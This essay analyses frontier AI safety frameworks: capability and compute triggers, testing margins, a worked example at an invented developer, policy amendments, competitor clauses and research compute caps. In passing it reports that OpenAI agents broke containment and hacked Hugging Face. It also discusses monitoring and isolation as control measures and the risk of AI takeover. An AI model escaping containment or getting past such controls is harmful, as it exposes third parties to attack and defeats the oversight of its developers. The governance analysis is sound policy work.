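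*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes a legislative example of combined triggers. Critics of California's SB 1047 expected its 10²⁶ FLOP threshold to cover more and more ordinary models as computing became cheaper, so the bill's drafters also required that the compute cost at least $100 million. The cost condition reduces false alarms but makes misses worse over time. If 10²⁶ operations cost exactly $100 million at the start and computation per dollar improves 1.3-fold a year, a run has to reach 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations after three years to meet both conditions, even though the compute needed for a given ability has fallen by then.

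### How early a test must warn

Evaluators test models only at intervals, and their tests never quite reveal everything a model can do, so OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's ability. A warning therefore has to trigger some distance below the dangerous level.

Let D be the dangerous level on a capability index and S the latest score. If e is the elicitation gap, a skilled user may already be getting S + e out of the model. If the developer's models improve by r points a year and the next test is Δt years away, that ability could reach S + e + r × Δt before anyone looks again. To keep it below D, the latest score has to satisfy

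S < D − (r × Δt + e)

The term in brackets is the safety margin. With progress of 14 points a year, quarterly tests and an elicitation gap of 5 points, the margin is 14 × 0.25 + 5, or 8.5 points. If progress doubles to 28 points a year, the margin grows to 12 points.

The same formula gives the longest safe gap between tests, (D − S − e) / r years. At 14 points a year, the next test is due within a year for a model 19 points below the dangerous level, within six months for one 12 points below, and within three months for one 8.5 points below. A framework should still set a maximum interval, because r may change before the next test.

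The 8.5-point margin is a minimum, because a model that scores just under the warning level may have a successor that is already dangerous at the next test, which leaves no time to build safeguards. If building them takes two months, Δt has to include those two months, and the margin rises to 10.8 points.

Progress also comes in jumps. Epoch AI's scores for Anthropic's public models rose from 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 to 174 for Fable 5.2, although part of the difference may come from recalculating the index. A margin of 8.5 points allows only 3.5 points for progress between tests. Testing every new model before anyone uses it, regardless of the testing schedule, solves most of this problem.

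Anthropic once had a fixed buffer of this kind, equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute. In October 2024, it replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how further progress would affect results, because it thought evaluation science wasn't mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. In the same update, it lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often rather than improve their tests. Both reasons are sensible, but in the example above, testing half as often raises the margin from 8.5 to 12 points, just as a doubling of progress does, so the longer interval called for a larger buffer.

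### Two years at an invented developer

Tarn, an invented company, finishes a new model every quarter. Its models gain 14 index points in the first year and 28 in the second. The dangerous level is 180, and the elicitation gap is 5 points. Tarn trains each model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP until month 12, then switches to a more efficient method that takes 5 × 10²⁵.

Under the fixed design, Tarn must test models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and the warning level stays at 171.5. Under the adjusting design, the compute threshold falls tenfold a year, and Tarn must also test any model that reaches a score of 160, however little compute it took to train. Tarn recalculates the margin every quarter from its long-run pace or its latest quarter's pace, whichever is faster.

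| Month | Score | Score plus elicitation gap | Fixed design | Adjusting design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 155 | Tested, no warning | Tested, no warning |
| 6 | 157 | 162 | Tested, no warning | Tested, no warning |
| 12 | 164 | 169 | Tested, no warning | Tested, no warning |
| 15 | 171 | 176 | Not tested | Warning, since the level is now 168 |
| 18 | 178 | 183 | Not tested, released without safeguards | Released with safeguards |
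| 21 | 185 | 190 | Not tested, released without safeguards | Released with safeguards |
| 24 | None | Unknown | Tested, but no duty without a score | Counts as dangerous |

The fixed design fails at month 15 because the new method takes Tarn's models below the compute threshold. Voluntary testing wouldn't have helped, because the score of 171 is half a point below the old warning level and the next model is already dangerous. The gap is that small partly because of the numbers chosen here, but when models gain seven points a quarter, a warning level set for the slower pace is reached too late about half the time.

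At month 24, Tarn trains a much larger model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the fixed design applies again. But the model scores above 90% on every test in the index and has no valid score to compare with the warning level.

The adjusting design also has drawbacks. By month 24 its compute threshold is 10²⁴ FLOP, so many small firms have to report their models. The design also reacts to noise. If each score has a standard error of 1.5 points, ordinary progress over a quarter will look like a doubling about one time in 20. Tarn would then pay for specialist tests earlier than necessary, which is a minor problem compared with releasing the month-18 model unprotected.

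### Decay by amendment

Tarn could undo the adjusting design by editing one line. The advocacy group ARI argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that all three leading developers weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises within two years. That description covers both reasonable corrections and convenient retreats, which are often hard to tell apart.

Under Anthropic's old policy, the company started from strong protections and could lower them if competitors did less. Under version 3.0, as Williams and Freund explain, it starts from weaker protections and adds to them if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead. The new version also lists required measures only one capability level ahead, instead of two.

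Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed one threshold altogether. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, Anthropic had to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new version kept only the higher threshold, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Anthropic made the change in February 2026, the same month that most of its automated tests could no longer rule out the entry-level ability in Claude Opus 4.6.

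Anthropic made a smaller change with similar timing. On 14 May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 security had to stop, and it switched on ASL-3 for the first time that same month. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. This is plausible, but an outsider can't tell whether the company would have reached the same conclusion if no model had been close to the threshold.

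OpenAI's framework did not set a standard for Critical models, and the company expected to update it before any model reached that level. Instead, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI began rewriting the framework after Astra had neared the threshold. It then designated Astra as Critical in an announcement that also covered the safeguards such a model requires. A company that sets the standard this late already knows what its model can do and which safeguards it can put in place.

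One good reason to allow amendments is that people wrote the first rules knowing very little. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own. By 2024, the company had concluded that this ability, at the level it had originally described, didn't need them, so it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that leads to more testing. Had it kept the old rule, it would have spent heavily on protections it no longer thought necessary. Williams and Freund add that an honest revision is better than a commitment the company will not follow, and they want companies to keep experimenting with their frameworks.

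This defence is a convincing argument for changing rules, but it doesn't show that a developer alone should decide when to change them and how to word the new ones. A developer learns most about a threshold when a model approaches it, which is also when the developer has the most to gain from moving it.

### Clauses that depend on competitors

Some clauses let a developer's duties change without an amendment to its policy. Anthropic's first policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 Anthropic widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. In return, it promised to press the US government to act.

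The current policy has three clauses about competitors. The first is the promise to delay if Anthropic is clearly ahead. Under the second, Anthropic will match its competitors' overall protection, delaying if needed, if it has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models have contained the catastrophic risks. Under the third, it will make a significant effort to match any single competitor's better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost, though it won't necessarily delay to do so.

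Neither promise to delay applies if one competitor is equally advanced and careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in that case, but it doesn't commit to doing so. The case matters because the leading developers have similarly capable models. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index, so Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that nobody would soon match it.

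OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable protections. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's in one important respect. OpenAI's safeguards stay in place if it doesn't know what a competitor is doing, whereas Anthropic's promises to delay don't take effect without that knowledge. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which clause applies. But OpenAI's rule is weak if the least careful developer has very poor safeguards, because slightly better ones satisfy the comparison. Only OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk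 then prevents a large reduction in its safeguards.

### Making a trigger harder to loosen

**Notice periods.** A notice period is a delay between publishing a new rule and putting it into effect. Anthropic only promises to publish a new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect, so it could loosen a threshold and release a model under the new wording on the same day. To prevent this, the notice period has to be longer than the time between a model's first test results and its release. Alternatively, a framework could apply a looser rule only to models whose training starts after the rule is published. Either approach delays harmless models when the old rule was wrong. At the recent pace, a six-month wait amounts to about seven index points of progress, which no leading developer would want to lose. A framework could let an outside reviewer shorten the wait in clear cases.

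**Harder procedures for loosening than for tightening.** At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that oversees the company's mission. The procedure is the same whether a change loosens or tightens a rule. A better one would let the responsible officer tighten a rule at once but require published evidence and the trust's consent to loosen it, much like the asymmetric procedure for compute thresholds.

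It is hard to decide which changes count as loosening. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the threshold for novel weapons covered significant help with weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Since May 2026, the threshold has been stricter in one way, because damage comparable to COVID-19 is enough, and looser in another, because the model must be able to replace scarce human experts. A workable test is to list possible models and check whether the old wording would have covered any that the new wording misses. If so, the change counts as loosening, even if it also makes the threshold stricter in other ways.

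If rules are hard to loosen, developers may also choose high thresholds or vague language from the start. This is a serious drawback while frameworks are voluntary, and probably the best reason to make the first duties easy to meet.

**Outside review.** Anthropic must obtain an external review of a risk report only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information that readers need to judge its conclusions. Because both conditions must hold, this trigger is prone to misses, though the trust can also request a review. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the company asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. A separate annual review covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures. Neither requirement covers proposed changes to the policy, where an outsider's objection might be most useful.

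In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot that places assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce inside the company. They will look at alignment, safeguards and monitoring, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said outside researchers would get "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive.

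Developers gain from weak tests if they have no duties until a model has a valid score. Treating an unmeasurable model as over the line gives them a reason to pay for better tests, because every duty applies in the meantime. This default works well for affordable safeguards, as the precautionary activations in biology showed. If it triggered a halt, however, it could stop all frontier development until someone invents a harder test. Instead of a halt, a framework could restrict the riskiest uses for a fixed period and require new evidence from the developer before lifting the restriction.

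### Duties attached to the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, would avoid much of this by regulating companies instead of models. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The figure is only an illustration.

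One argument for company-level triggers is that it is hard to define a model. Developers restart failed training runs from saved copies, combine models and modify old ones. If a company uses a covered model to discover a better design, and then trains a new model below the compute threshold, lawmakers have to decide whether the duties that applied to the old model also apply to the new one. They don't need to decide this if the trigger applies to the company. The developer could report on any major new capability in its systems at regular intervals, and before any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability.

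Some dangers also don't come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal an algorithmic secret, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might connect a strong agent that knows nothing about pathogens to a weaker model that knows about them. A trigger based on a model's dangerous properties also gives developers a reason not to look for those properties.

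A company could try to split its spending among several legal entities, but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that banking and labour law already have tests for common control. With so few frontier developers, a split would also be easy to notice. They are more worried by the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to companies well behind the frontier, and they admit that they have no very good answer to it.

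Better algorithms make that objection pressing. If the compute needed for an ability falls tenfold a year and computation per dollar rises 1.3-fold, an ability that costs $1 billion to train today will cost about $77 million in a year and $6 million in two. A spending trigger would keep covering the developers most likely to reach new abilities first, and would need updating less often than a compute threshold, but it would miss most of the developers who follow. Spending also doesn't show which safeguards a model needs, so a spending trigger could replace the filter in a layered design but not the dangerous-capability tests.

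Ball and Ramakrishnan also discuss a hybrid, in which training one model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP places duties on the whole company. They call it a possible intermediate step and note that it keeps some of the drawbacks of a model-based trigger. California's SB 53 uses a version of this hybrid.

### Reviewing every model before each wider use

A developer can also review every model instead of using a filter to choose which ones to review. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for three stages: research, use by the company's own staff, and release. OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Because this review has no threshold, efficiency gains can't exempt a model from it.

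This approach also applies some of the scrutiny before release. After its agents broke containment and hacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI concluded that isolated computing environments alone couldn't contain highly capable models. OpenAI now monitors most internal and external uses, including all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

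Dangerous behaviour can still appear within a stage, because a model may gain new abilities during a long reinforcement learning run. OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of that kind. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treats safety cases as a goal because AI models are harder to analyse than aircraft.

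Reviewing every model removes the need for a trigger for testing, but reviewers must still decide what to do with the results. Without a written threshold for refusing approval, they have to rely on judgement. They may also become less attentive if they approve model after model. Two two-week reviews would delay a release by about four weeks, or roughly one index point at the recent pace. A large developer can tolerate this delay, but a regulator that tried to review every model in the economy would again need a filter to select which ones to review.

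### Capping research compute

All the designs so far leave developers free to keep improving their algorithms. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post about common limits, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that this makes limits on models a poor way to slow AI development. While a developer keeps its models at the limit, its algorithmic progress continues to accumulate. If a rival country steals the results, the developer will probably abandon the limit and use all of that accumulated progress.

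Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms account for a little over half of frontier progress, or about 7.5 of the 14 index points a year. At that rate, after two years at a limit, a developer could gain about 15 points in its next training run without using more compute, well beyond the safety margin of 8.5 points. The developer could reduce the danger by raising the limit in steps and testing at each one, as long as competition or theft didn't force it to hurry.

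Stein-Perlman seems right that limiting only models lets untested algorithmic progress build up. Still, holding models below a dangerous level protects people while the limit lasts, and safety research can progress in the meantime. If AI systems do much of the research, capping their ability also slows algorithmic progress.

Stein-Perlman prefers caps on compute and, as a second choice, deployment lags, which are waiting periods before a developer puts a new model to use. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a compute cap could work. Each company would log all the work on its chips and classify it by whether it improves AI capabilities. It would publish the share of work in each category, perhaps every two weeks, along with a description of about 30 randomly chosen projects it classified as unrelated to capabilities. An independent auditor would check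 the figures.

The company then shifts compute away from capabilities research. In one illustration, that research falls from 64% of compute to 19%, while the share serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. A cap therefore costs less than a pause, because the company can earn money with the freed chips.

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI rapidly improves itself) by one year. They think this most likely wouldn't be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to prepare a more durable policy. They say they published quickly and aren't very confident in any particular detail.

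A cut from 64% to 15% leaves a little under a quarter of the research compute. In Cotra's simple model, where labour and compute matter equally, algorithmic progress would run at about half its former pace. It could slow more if AI systems do most of the research, because the cap also covers the compute they run on.

A percentage cap weakens as companies buy chips. If a developer's total compute grows 3.3-fold a year, 15% of the total will equal 64% of the original total after about 15 months. To keep slowing research after that, the cap would have to fall or be set as an absolute amount.

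The cap also depends on how projects are classified, which is uncertain. Dean and Larsen count any work with some benefit to capabilities, which includes much safety research. A company at its cap might cut that research first. It could also mislabel projects or run experiments on someone else's chips. Dean and Larsen think their basic method wouldn't be reliable under such pressure, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If this means six percentage points of total compute, a company with a 15% cap could use 21%, or 1.4 times its allowance.

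For now, they suggest that companies put the disclosures in the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires, and later move them to financial filings or another channel with real liability for false statements. Even an honest company under a cap could train a model that helps someone build a weapon, so the model would still need dangerous-capability tests before release.
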